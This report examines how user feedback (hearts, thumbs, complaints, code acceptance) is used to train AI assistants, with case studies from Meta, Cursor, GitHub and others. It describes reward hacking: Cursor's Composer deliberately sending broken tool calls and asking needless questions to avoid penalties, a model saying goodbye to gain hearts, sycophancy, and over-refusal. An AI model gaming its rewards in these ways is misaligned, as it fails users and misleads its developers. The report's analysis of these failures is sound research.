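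The researchers wrote artificial conversations that imitated this kind of pressure, and trained new models on replies that another copy of Claude had graded against Anthropic's written principles. They then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the thumbs buttons. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused this, since much else had changed between the models. But the method is a sensible use of feedback, because it uses the buttons to collect difficult conversations without assuming that the users' ratings were right.

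### Meta's test with heart reactions

Meta's experiment is easier to interpret because the three versions of the model it compared differed in only one respect. Han and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it with three reward models. One predicted which replies expert annotators would find helpful, one penalised unsafe replies, and one predicted whether a Meta AI user would react to a reply with a heart. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, and varied only the weight on hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

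| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The 28% rise is much more certain than the 9.7% rise, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

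The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. Under the formula from InstructGPT, an annotator would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time after a fall of 0.25 points and about 52% of the time after a fall of 0.07 points, so the loss was modest.

Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated, yet training on hearts still lowered helpfulness. They think this is because a model can change only so much during training, so optimizing for one reward leaves less room to improve on the others. Meta measured the drop in helpfulness, whereas OpenAI believes, without a comparable measurement, that something similar happened to its main reward signal in April 2025.

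The replies changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not test for sycophancy, which is different from warmth. For example, the heart model gave a high score to a reply that encouraged a user to leave "the thug life", which was friendly but hardly agreed with the user. However, the model was also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so it would have done little to prevent friendly but false replies.

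The oddest result was that the assistant began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. The version with the lower weight on hearts answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye, and did so again after each new message. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The heart model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, which led the assistant to say goodbye at the wrong times.

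This trick contributed very little to the 28%. About 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye" than before. If each had doubled its chance of a heart, from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would have added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Training can evidently teach a model a strange habit for a tiny reward, and a company that looked only at total hearts would not notice it.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies. Some users were probably glad to lose "How can I help you further?", but the change could hurt people who needed the assistant to ask for more information. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which should discourage goodbyes at the start of a conversation but still allow them at the end.

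The heart model gave valid refusals low scores, but this had less effect than one might expect. The researchers removed the examples that caused the problem from its training data, which barely helped, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Unsafe replies rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions, while needless refusals fell slightly. The safety reward seems to have offset most of the pressure to comply, and a company without one would probably see a bigger change.

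### Thumbs-downs and returning users

Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts, the odds of returning were 1.08 times as high. The equivalent figures were 1.05 for thumbs-ups and 0.93 for thumbs-downs.

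Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of users would otherwise return, a thumbs-down rate ten points higher would correspond to a return rate of about 38%, and a thumbs-up rate ten points higher to about 41%.

The data don't show that a company can keep users by reducing thumbs-downs. A bad answer can make someone both click thumbs-down and leave. Better answers reduce both problems, but if the assistant only becomes so polite that people don't like to click, they may leave anyway. The users who click may also differ from the rest in ways the study didn't control for. For example, someone who wants help with a task the chatbot can't do may rate it badly and leave, whatever its tone.

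A proper test would randomly give some users a version trained to draw fewer thumbs-downs and count how many came back. Meta's A/B test had the right design, but it used hearts instead of thumbs-downs, and the published results don't include how many users returned. OpenAI's results for HH, a version of ChatGPT, are closer to what is needed, because users who got HH in an A/B test came back more often. But OpenAI had to withdraw HH, so a higher return rate can't show that an assistant has become more useful.

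### What carries over from hearts to complaints

A bland reply that commits to nothing and leaves the user unmoved earns nothing under a reward for hearts, but gets the best possible score under a penalty for complaints. Training on hearts should therefore push an assistant to charm people, while training on complaints should push it to avoid annoying them, and flattery can do both.

Meta's model learned to say goodbye because happy users leave hearts at the end of a conversation. Its goodbyes look evasive, but they are therefore doubtful evidence of what training on complaints would do. Such training might discourage needless goodbyes because they annoy users, or encourage them because a conversation that ends early contains fewer mistakes to complain about. Nobody has published an experiment that tests which would happen.

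The low scores for refusals probably carry over, since people who vote in Chatbot Arena also dislike refusals. But refusals could still score differently on hearts than on complaints, because indifferent and furious users both give a refusal no heart, while only the furious ones are likely to complain.

ChatGPT's April update is more directly relevant because its new reward included thumbs-downs, but the reward also included thumbs-ups, and OpenAI introduced it alongside several other changes. OpenAI has not said whether thumbs-downs became rarer under HH. Users clearly preferred HH's replies in the A/B tests, but that is a different measure, since a version can win more comparisons while its worst replies make a minority of users angrier than before.

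## Coding assistants in use: how Cursor's models learned to avoid bad ratings

A programmer usually finds out quickly whether an assistant's code runs, so complaints about code should track task success better than complaints about medical or personal advice do. Cursor, an AI code editor, has trained two models on its users' reactions. Tab suggests code while the user types. Composer is an agent that carries out written requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build.

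### When showing nothing is right

Tab shows suggestions without the user asking for them. The user accepts one by pressing a key or rejects it by continuing to type. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds and breaks the user's concentration, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that Tab was the first model Cursor trained on live reactions and that the method was "highly effective". De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), who work at Cursor's rival JetBrains, write in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that this kind of training could remove the need for a separate model that decides when to generate a suggestion.

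The arithmetic of such training is simple. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of a, a rejected one costs b, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion is worth

p × a − (1 − p) × b

which is above zero only if p is greater than b/(a + b). With invented values of a = 2 and b = 1, the model should show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is better than one in three. Raising b to 2 moves the threshold to one in two. Developers can therefore make the model as quiet as they like by changing the ratio of the two rewards.

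Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out where the threshold should be if the aim is to save the programmer time:

threshold = (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit an accepted suggestion)

If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 20, editing an accepted suggestion takes 5, and suggestions appear without delay, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%. The reward formula gives the same threshold if a is the 12 seconds that an accepted suggestion saves and b is the 3 seconds that a rejected one wastes. A score of 0 for silence is also fair, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing.

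These times are hard to predict, so Mozannar and colleagues predicted only whether programmers would accept a suggestion. They used records from 535 programmers working with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. Their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions shown, and programmers would have rejected 95% of those anyway.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

A model can raise its acceptance rate by hiding useful suggestions along with the bad ones, as long as it hides more of the bad ones. Checking for this requires knowing how many suggestions people still accept. GitHub has published figures for three releases of a Copilot model that predicts the programmer's next edit, each compared with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the other two changes, assuming the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

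| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

After the May release, programmers saw about a fifth fewer suggestions but accepted as many as before. After the November release, they missed a few suggestions they would have accepted. GitHub used another AI model's grades, rather than live clicks, as the reward in training, but it used live acceptance and hide rates to decide what to release. Its first attempt, trained on finished code changes, was so cautious that it often suggested nothing and did worse than an ordinary language model.

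De Moor and colleagues got a less clear result at JetBrains, where they tested a filter that hides suggestions the user will probably reject. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. That fall could be chance, since each language had at most 278 users, but their tests on past data also pointed to a loss. They warn that acceptance mainly tracks how productive programmers feel, and cite a study of early-2025 tools in which experienced developers thought AI made them 20% faster when it slowed them down by about as much.

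People also readily accept trivial suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company at first optimised Copilot for acceptance but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, as Mozannar and colleagues had warned. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. One early version trained with reinforcement learning instead wrote too much, padding its code with comments until GitHub added a penalty for them.

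### How users' responses reach Composer

Composer's users have asked for something, so doing nothing is no longer harmless. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that can produce a new version of the agent every five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, across billions of tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards.
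3. Training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to make sure it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

The speed matters because the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Training on an older version's conversations would make the model more likely to take some habit too far. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

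Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues added live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They report these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

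Cursor doesn't say whether these changes are relative. If they are, the improvements are small. About 7% of turns with Google's in-house assistant were negative in tone. If Composer started from a similar rate, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean one fewer dissatisfied message in about 450 turns. Cursor also hasn't published the number of users or a margin of error.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses in its A/B tests. The first is the fraction of the agent's code that remains after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next messages. If the user moves on to another feature, the agent probably did its job, and if the user pastes in an error report, it probably didn't. Code survival is a closer measure of task success than a thumbs rating because it depends on what the user does later. Cursor hasn't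 said how much weight it gives either measure in training.

Both measures also leave out code that the agent never wrote. Suppose that 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky, and that 90% of the easy edits survive but only 40% of the risky ones do. In total, 80 edits survive. If the agent asks a question instead of attempting the risky edits, the survival rate rises from 80% to 90% and there are fewer failed edits to complain about, but users get 72 lasting edits instead of 80. Cursor's results don't include the number of edits each version made, so nobody outside the company can tell whether some of the improvement came this way.

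Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* offers further evidence that developers' behaviour can teach a model to write better code. It reports that training on this behaviour improved the accuracy of the company's code completion about as much as doubling the size of the model. The company used its own benchmark, but accuracy is a better test of code than how often developers accept suggestions.

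### Broken tool calls

Composer opens files and runs programs through tool calls. Some of these calls are invalid, for example because they name a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose, using invented values, that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a discarded attempt scores 0. The same formula as for Tab then makes trying worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 50%. On a task with an 80% chance, an honest attempt averages +0.6, so the agent works normally. On a task with a 20% chance, an honest attempt averages −0.6, so the agent scores better by making a broken call, which is discarded. The broken call played the same role in Composer's rewards as showing no suggestion does in Tab's, but Composer's user was waiting for an answer.

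Exempting the broken calls from the penalty for failing was enough to make this happen, even without rewarding them. The flu assistant's discarded deflections were exempt in the same way. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its calls "deliberately", but the process doesn't require intention.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the example, a broken call now carries a penalty of 1, so any attempt with some chance of success is better than a broken call.

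That fix gets weaker as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the reward for the whole task. For this later model, the company added a more precise method, which inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, to make a valid call more likely. At that step only, it then trains the model to give the same probabilities without the hint.

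### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. In the example above, attempting the task with a 20% chance of success still averages −0.6 and a broken call now scores −1, but asking a question scores 0.

Needless questions are harder to eliminate than broken calls because many questions are useful. Requests to coding agents are often vague. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public benchmarks with one the company built from its engineers' real sessions. The typical task description has 390 characters in Cursor's benchmark and 1,185 to 3,055 in the public ones. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous and not to rush into editing.

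Jackson and colleagues say the problem was that the incentive to ask "never reverses". However many questions Composer asked, the reward never began to favour editing again. They attribute this to a quirk in the reward function but don't describe it. A reward that only punished bad edits would behave like this. If a good edit scores 0 and a bad one −1, even an edit with a 99% chance of being right averages −0.01, while a question scores 0.

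Composer's editing rate fell steeply, as arrests did in Los Angeles. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though it hasn't said what it changed. For Composer 2, Cursor lists separate tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. A company needs both tests, because an agent that never edits code would get a perfect score on the second.

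Cursor gives no figures for how often either problem occurred, and outsiders can't check its account. But companies don't usually gain by inventing embarrassing failures, and both problems follow from the rewards Cursor describes.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any step between the user's response and the reward, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a problem they can fix.

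Cursor adds the condition that the reward has to capture what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and there is nothing left to hack. In both of Cursor's failures, the reward didn't capture this. Pointless questions probably annoyed users, but "yes, go ahead" isn't a dissatisfied message, and the reward kept favouring questions. Cursor caught the drop in editing through monitoring, but doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls.

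Monitoring also catches cheating when no real users are involved. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor saw the model start leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal for everything, and added rewards to correct this. Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features deleted from a codebase, and automatic tests checked the result. Cursor's monitoring tools showed that the model had once worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

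Cursor is right that real users offer something a simulation lacks, since they may complain about problems nobody expected, while a simulated user objects only to what its designers thought of. Those complaints are much more useful when someone reads them and looks for the cause than when software turns them straight into a reward and the model finds a way to avoid complaints without fixing the problem.

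Real users also have to notice a problem in time. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a week later may come too late to be included. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' study approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems plausible for software that either works or doesn't, but a larger piece of code also has more places where users could miss a mistake.

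Cursor trained its later models heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a model it trained with SpaceXAI, says the training data included records of developers working with agents. However, the reinforcement learning it describes used problems for which engineers had specified how to verify a solution. Models can still take shortcuts on such tasks, as the cache file showed. But if an agent sends a broken call or stops to ask a needless question, the tests fail because the feature hasn't been built.

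## Attempts to learn from user feedback and to correct it

Cursor fixed its reward after its engineers saw the model misbehave. Other researchers have tried to work out in advance which feedback is worth learning from. Their results are mixed, and in one early test with real users, the model learned nothing from the ratings.

### Stars and searches on eBay

eBay used software to translate English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and a row of five stars for rating the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to improve a translation model with about 148,000 of these ratings.

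The shoppers' star ratings were a poor measure of translation quality. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the annotators also agreed poorly with one another. Three other annotators judged whether the shoppers' ratings were fair and accepted 42% of them. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones, so the low ratings were less reliable. Some shoppers may have been rating the photo, the product or the whole purchase.

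Training the translation model on users' star ratings gave the same result as training it on randomly shuffled ratings. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation, the model's score fell from 28.38 to 28.19 in both cases. Training it to imitate only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but imitating a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16. The improvement came almost entirely from seeing product titles, which were missing from the model's earlier training.

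Kreutzer and colleagues got better results from clicks that shoppers made for their own purposes. When a Spanish speaker searched and clicked on a translated title in the results, the researchers rewarded the words in that title that matched her search. If she typed "candado" for a lock and the title said "cerradura", that word received no reward. Compared with imitation alone, this method raised the score for using shoppers' own words from 63 to 68, while BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52. The gain was modest, and the reward was easy to hack. A model trained on it alone would have learned to write only search terms, so the researchers combined the reward with imitation of whole titles.

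### Helpers and trolls

Some users give bad feedback on purpose. When crowdworkers reviewed messages the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, they judged 31% poor, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to learn from the public without learning from trolls.

Researchers trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages from users who had each labelled about ten. Half the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find the trolls, the researchers trained the model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels in the rest. They discarded every label from users who disagreed with the model too often, and only the disputed labels from other users.

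| Training labels | Errors on new messages |
|---|---|
| Honest users only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no filter | 31% |
| Half trolls, disputed labels removed | 19% |
| Half trolls, suspicious users and disputed labels removed | 12% |
| Half trolls, removed by someone who knows the true labels | 8% |

On the BlenderBot 3 logs, looking at a user's whole record also worked better than judging single messages. But the filter raised errors from 21% to 28% when trolls sent only subtle unsafe messages and labelled all of them safe. Ju and colleagues suspect that the model had too little to check those labels against, because nobody had labelled similar messages correctly.

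Complaints about true answers would cause the same difficulty. The filter treats labels as reliable if they fit the rest of the data, so if most flu patients click thumbs-down on the antibiotics answer, it will misclassify the few who click thumbs-up as trolls. It can remove pranks but not a bias that most users share.

### Complaints in chat logs

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* looked for typed feedback in two public logs. WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS from people who were mostly comparing models.

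The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each conversation and some worked examples, and it sorted the user's follow-up messages. It labelled each one as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for something the reply had left out. The researchers checked its labels against their own hand labels for 109 conversations. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the actual feedback. Training data collected this way will therefore contain many mislabelled messages.

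It is also unclear what should count as a complaint. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classed about 36% of follow-up messages in WildChat as new attempts with feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found negative feedback in 17% of a sample from the same log.

Refusals provoked few of the complaints in these logs. They made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before a complaint as before any other message. Requests that led to praise, however, were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. The researchers therefore focused on complaints.

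The researchers compared several ways of training two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. KTO trained the models directly on the praised and criticised replies. For every other method, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to imitate. These are the results for WildChat. GPT-4 graded both tests, and higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
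|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised replies | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also took account of the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Taking the complaint into account gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, a set of longer and more complex requests from real users, it did much worse than ignoring the complaint. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating a stronger model rather than from feedback.

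One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already say clearly what the user wants. A complaint often adds a new requirement. For example, a user asks for a chart, gets one, and then asks for a label on the y-axis. A model trained on many such cases learns to guess at unstated wishes and may follow clear instructions less closely.

Another of their tests supports this. On LMSYS, a reward model compared answers written with the complaint in view against answers written from scratch. It preferred the answers written with the complaint in view 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but 19% of the time when it could see only the original request. The revised answers suited what the user said later rather than his original request.

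### Learning from the follow-up message itself

Unlike a thumbs-down, a typed complaint gives a reason. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, from Meta, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its reply in response to the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. The paper also trained a comparison version on new answers that the model wrote without seeing the complaint.

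| | Untrained | Trained on fresh answers | Trained on rewrites using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to ChatGPT's original reply, as judged by a model standing in for the user | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |

So the model could get most of the benefit without being told what the user had complained about. The complaint helped more when the judge took the individual user's tastes into account.

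Complaints were more clearly useful in mathematics. Simulated users told the model which step of a solution seemed wrong, without correcting it, and training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But human checkers had already marked the wrong steps, so the simulated users never complained about a correct one, and the result covers only accurate complaints.

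A newer method works out which part of a reply the user objected to. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely each word of its own reply was. The training signal for each word (strictly, each token) is

log(probability after seeing the follow-up / probability before)

If a word's probability drops from 40% to 10%, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely next time. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no and gets a whole sentence. After he complains, the signal is negative for the extra words. When the next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero, so messages that aren't feedback have little effect on training.

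Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations rich in user feedback. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard maths and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. The results are decent for feedback that nobody had to label, but the gains in maths and coding are small and unreliable.

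None of the tests measured sycophancy. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises whatever the user in the conversation values, and they warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading replies. Suppose the flu patient answers that antibiotics cured him last winter. Given that reply, a model that tends to back down when challenged will assign its correction a lower probability, and training will make the correction rarer. The method therefore relies on the model already being able to distinguish when to maintain its answer.

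Software that interprets user feedback can also mistake politeness for approval. Kongsilp's experiments with nightly training included a simulated shop, where the model bought products for customers. Some customers gave up but warmly thanked the model for its effort. In three of five runs, the first night's training treated one to three of these failures as successes, and the model almost completely stopped buying anything. A stricter version of the software first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, which cut these misreadings from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five runs with this version did nearly as well for two weeks as training on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had lost most of the gain, for reasons Kongsilp couldn't establish.

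### A few hundred complaints about refusals

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 replies from WildChat, each labelled by how satisfied the user's next message sounded. On a benchmark that pairs a well-written wrong answer with a plainer right one, their model scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. So follow-up messages contain information about accuracy. The researchers think this is because users object to answers that are long and wrong.

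But users had also complained about justified refusals. A language model checked the complaints and corrected 572 of these cases, about 0.3% of the data.

| | Complaints about valid refusals left in | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the refusal when the request is harmful | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers the helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

Peng and colleagues stress the first row, where a very small correction had a very large effect. In the second row, fixing one kind of unfair complaint greatly increased the opposite error. The corrected reward model preferred a refusal to a helpful answer for 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%, so an assistant trained on it could easily become evasive. The corrected model is still better overall.

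### Having someone else judge the flagged replies

A company can review a reply because a user complained about it, but have someone other than the user decide whether it was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes doing this with ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual. The company collected more labelled comparisons and trained its reward models on them.

The imaginary assistant in the first section drew 10 complaints per 1,000 replies, five about bad replies and five about unwelcome truths. A competent labeller would uphold the first five complaints and reject the rest, so the antibiotics answer would become an example of a good reply. But users didn't notice another 100 mistakes in the same 1,000 replies, so the labeller would never see them. The labeller would miss agreeable falsehoods for the same reason.

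The chat-log experiment casts some doubt on whether complaints show where a model needs help. New answers to requests that had drawn complaints were no better as training data than new answers to random requests, except for Vicuna on MT-Bench. However, the experiment didn't test careful relabelling, because GPT-4o-mini just answered each request again and nobody checked whether the complaint had been fair.

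Flagged prompts can also serve as a test, and OpenAI has reported how often its later models make errors on them. They are useful because they are realistic questions that an earlier model is known to have got wrong, but this also biases the comparison in favor of a new model. For example, if two equally good models each fail on 10% of questions, independently of each other, then on questions flagged because the old model failed, the old model fails every time and the new one about 10% of the time. A fair test would also include questions that nobody had flagged.

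### Weighting ratings by the chance of getting them

If some users rate more readily than others, a company can count the reluctant ones more heavily. Inverse-probability weighting divides each rating by the chance that the user would give it:

estimated total = sum of (rating / probability of being rated)

In the earlier example with two groups of programmers, experienced users complained about 9% of their bad replies and beginners about 3%. Dividing each group's complaints by its complaint rate gives the true number of bad replies, which is 100 for both groups (9 / 0.09 and 3 / 0.03). When the assistant shortened its answers, raw complaints fell from 12 to 10.2, but the weighted total rose from 200 to 260, so training on the weighted total would no longer reward the change.

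Dividing each rating by the chance that a user would leave it corrects the bias only if the company knows what that chance depends on. Suppose 1,000 similar users read the same reply, and 500 are satisfied. Satisfied users click 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time, so the company gets 10 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs. It sees that 6% of users rated the reply, so it divides both counts by 0.06 and estimates 167 satisfied and 833 dissatisfied users, the same 1-to-5 ratio as the raw clicks. The right divisors are 0.02 for thumbs-ups and 0.10 for thumbs-downs, but to work those out, the company would have to know how the users who didn't rate the reply felt.

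Weighting also creates a practical problem when dislikes are rare. At one dislike per 600 sessions, a single click may have to represent hundreds of users, even if it was a prank. Developers can cap the weights, but that brings back some of the original bias.

Even with perfect weights, the company would only learn how all its users would have rated a reply. If most flu patients dislike the truth, the weighted ratings will reflect that dislike more accurately. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a related kind of weighting, based on how likely the model was to produce each translation rather than how likely a shopper was to rate it, but it didn't make the star ratings useful for training.

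### Asking a random sample

A company can find out how users who leave no feedback feel by asking in randomly chosen conversations, say one in 500, whether the reply helped. Because the company sets the sampling rate, it knows the chance of being asked.

A developer that asks users whether its assistant helped doesn't control who answers. Suppose it asks 1,000 people and 300 reply, of whom 240 (80%) say the assistant helped. If none of the other 700 were helped, the true figure is 24%, and if all of them were, it is 94%. A short question that most people answer is therefore more useful than a detailed one that most people skip. The people who tested a genomics assistant gave feedback on most of their conversations when asked, but they had joined a trial, and ordinary users have less reason to respond.

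Asking users whether they got what they needed should help with evasiveness. A user who gets an evasive reply may leave without complaining, so in a log of complaints he looks the same as a satisfied user. If the company asks him, he will probably say he didn't get what he needed. The wording matters, because asking whether he liked the reply would invite him to rate its tone.

Correcting for missing ratings helps much less when users can't judge the answers. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, all 200 participants rated the assistant, so missing ratings could not distort the averages. Participants still rated the misleading assistant about as highly as the honest one straight after the chat. The misleading assistant's early ratings had no detectable relationship with how well people's purchases turned out.

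### Waiting for the outcome

According to Liang and colleagues, the problem with early ratings is that a user who rates a conversation right after it ends is predicting how well things will go, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. They propose showing the rater an outcome that doesn't depend on the assistant's claims. In training, they used a language model to simulate that outcome.

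A false claim about a television no longer improves the assistant's rating, because the rating comes after the customer has discovered the claim was false. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, since the assistant can't use persuasion to improve the simulated result. They found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. The effect on sycophancy in general was small. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and training on later ratings lowered it to 0.667.

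Real outcomes are harder to use than simulated ones. They may take months to appear, and a company that has removed the link between a conversation and a user can't ask that user what happened. The outcome may also mislead. Flu usually clears up by itself, so a patient who took leftover antibiotics because the assistant agreed with him will probably feel better in a week and may credit the assistant. Most advice can't be checked as simply as whether a television has 8K resolution, and the user rarely sees what would have happened otherwise.

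This last point limits how much later ratings can reduce evasiveness. In the study with real people, participants who bought something learned whether it met their needs, while those who bought nothing learned nothing new. Being talked out of a good purchase would therefore not have lowered their ratings of the assistant. Similarly, a user who gets a vague answer often never finds out how a better one would have helped.

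### Requiring success before approval counts

In Meta's weighted mix of rewards, a reply's popularity can make up for its unhelpfulness. A developer can prevent this by first checking whether each reply did the task, then using users' reactions only to help choose among the replies that pass.

When the reactions are complaints, replies that fail the check have to score below the worst of those that pass. In the flu example, only corrections would pass. If the developer just ignores complaints about failing replies, agreements and deflections score 0 while corrections still average −0.06. With β = 0.01, corrections fall to 1% of replies. Cursor made a similar mistake with its broken tool calls. Giving failing replies −0.1 is enough to make corrections 99.5% of replies, even though users complain about corrections as often as before.

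The closest thing to a test on real conversations is the quality filter in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. Before training, the researchers removed rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filter, learning from complaints improved the model by only 2.5 points on the tests based on individual users and 3.3 on standard ones. With it, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. But the filter relied on reward model scores, which don't quite measure task success. Language models also graded the results, and their grades may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model's scores.

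Kongsilp's experiments used a true measure of success. In the simulated shop, training only on verified successes raised the score from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week, and the score held for two months. But in customer service, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13% over 30 days. About three quarters of its successes had come from airline customers, so it mostly practised airline tasks. It got somewhat better at those, while its success rate at phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. There were only three runs and the tests were small, but it would be sensible to set a separate minimum for each kind of task, so that easy successes in one can't hide failures in another.

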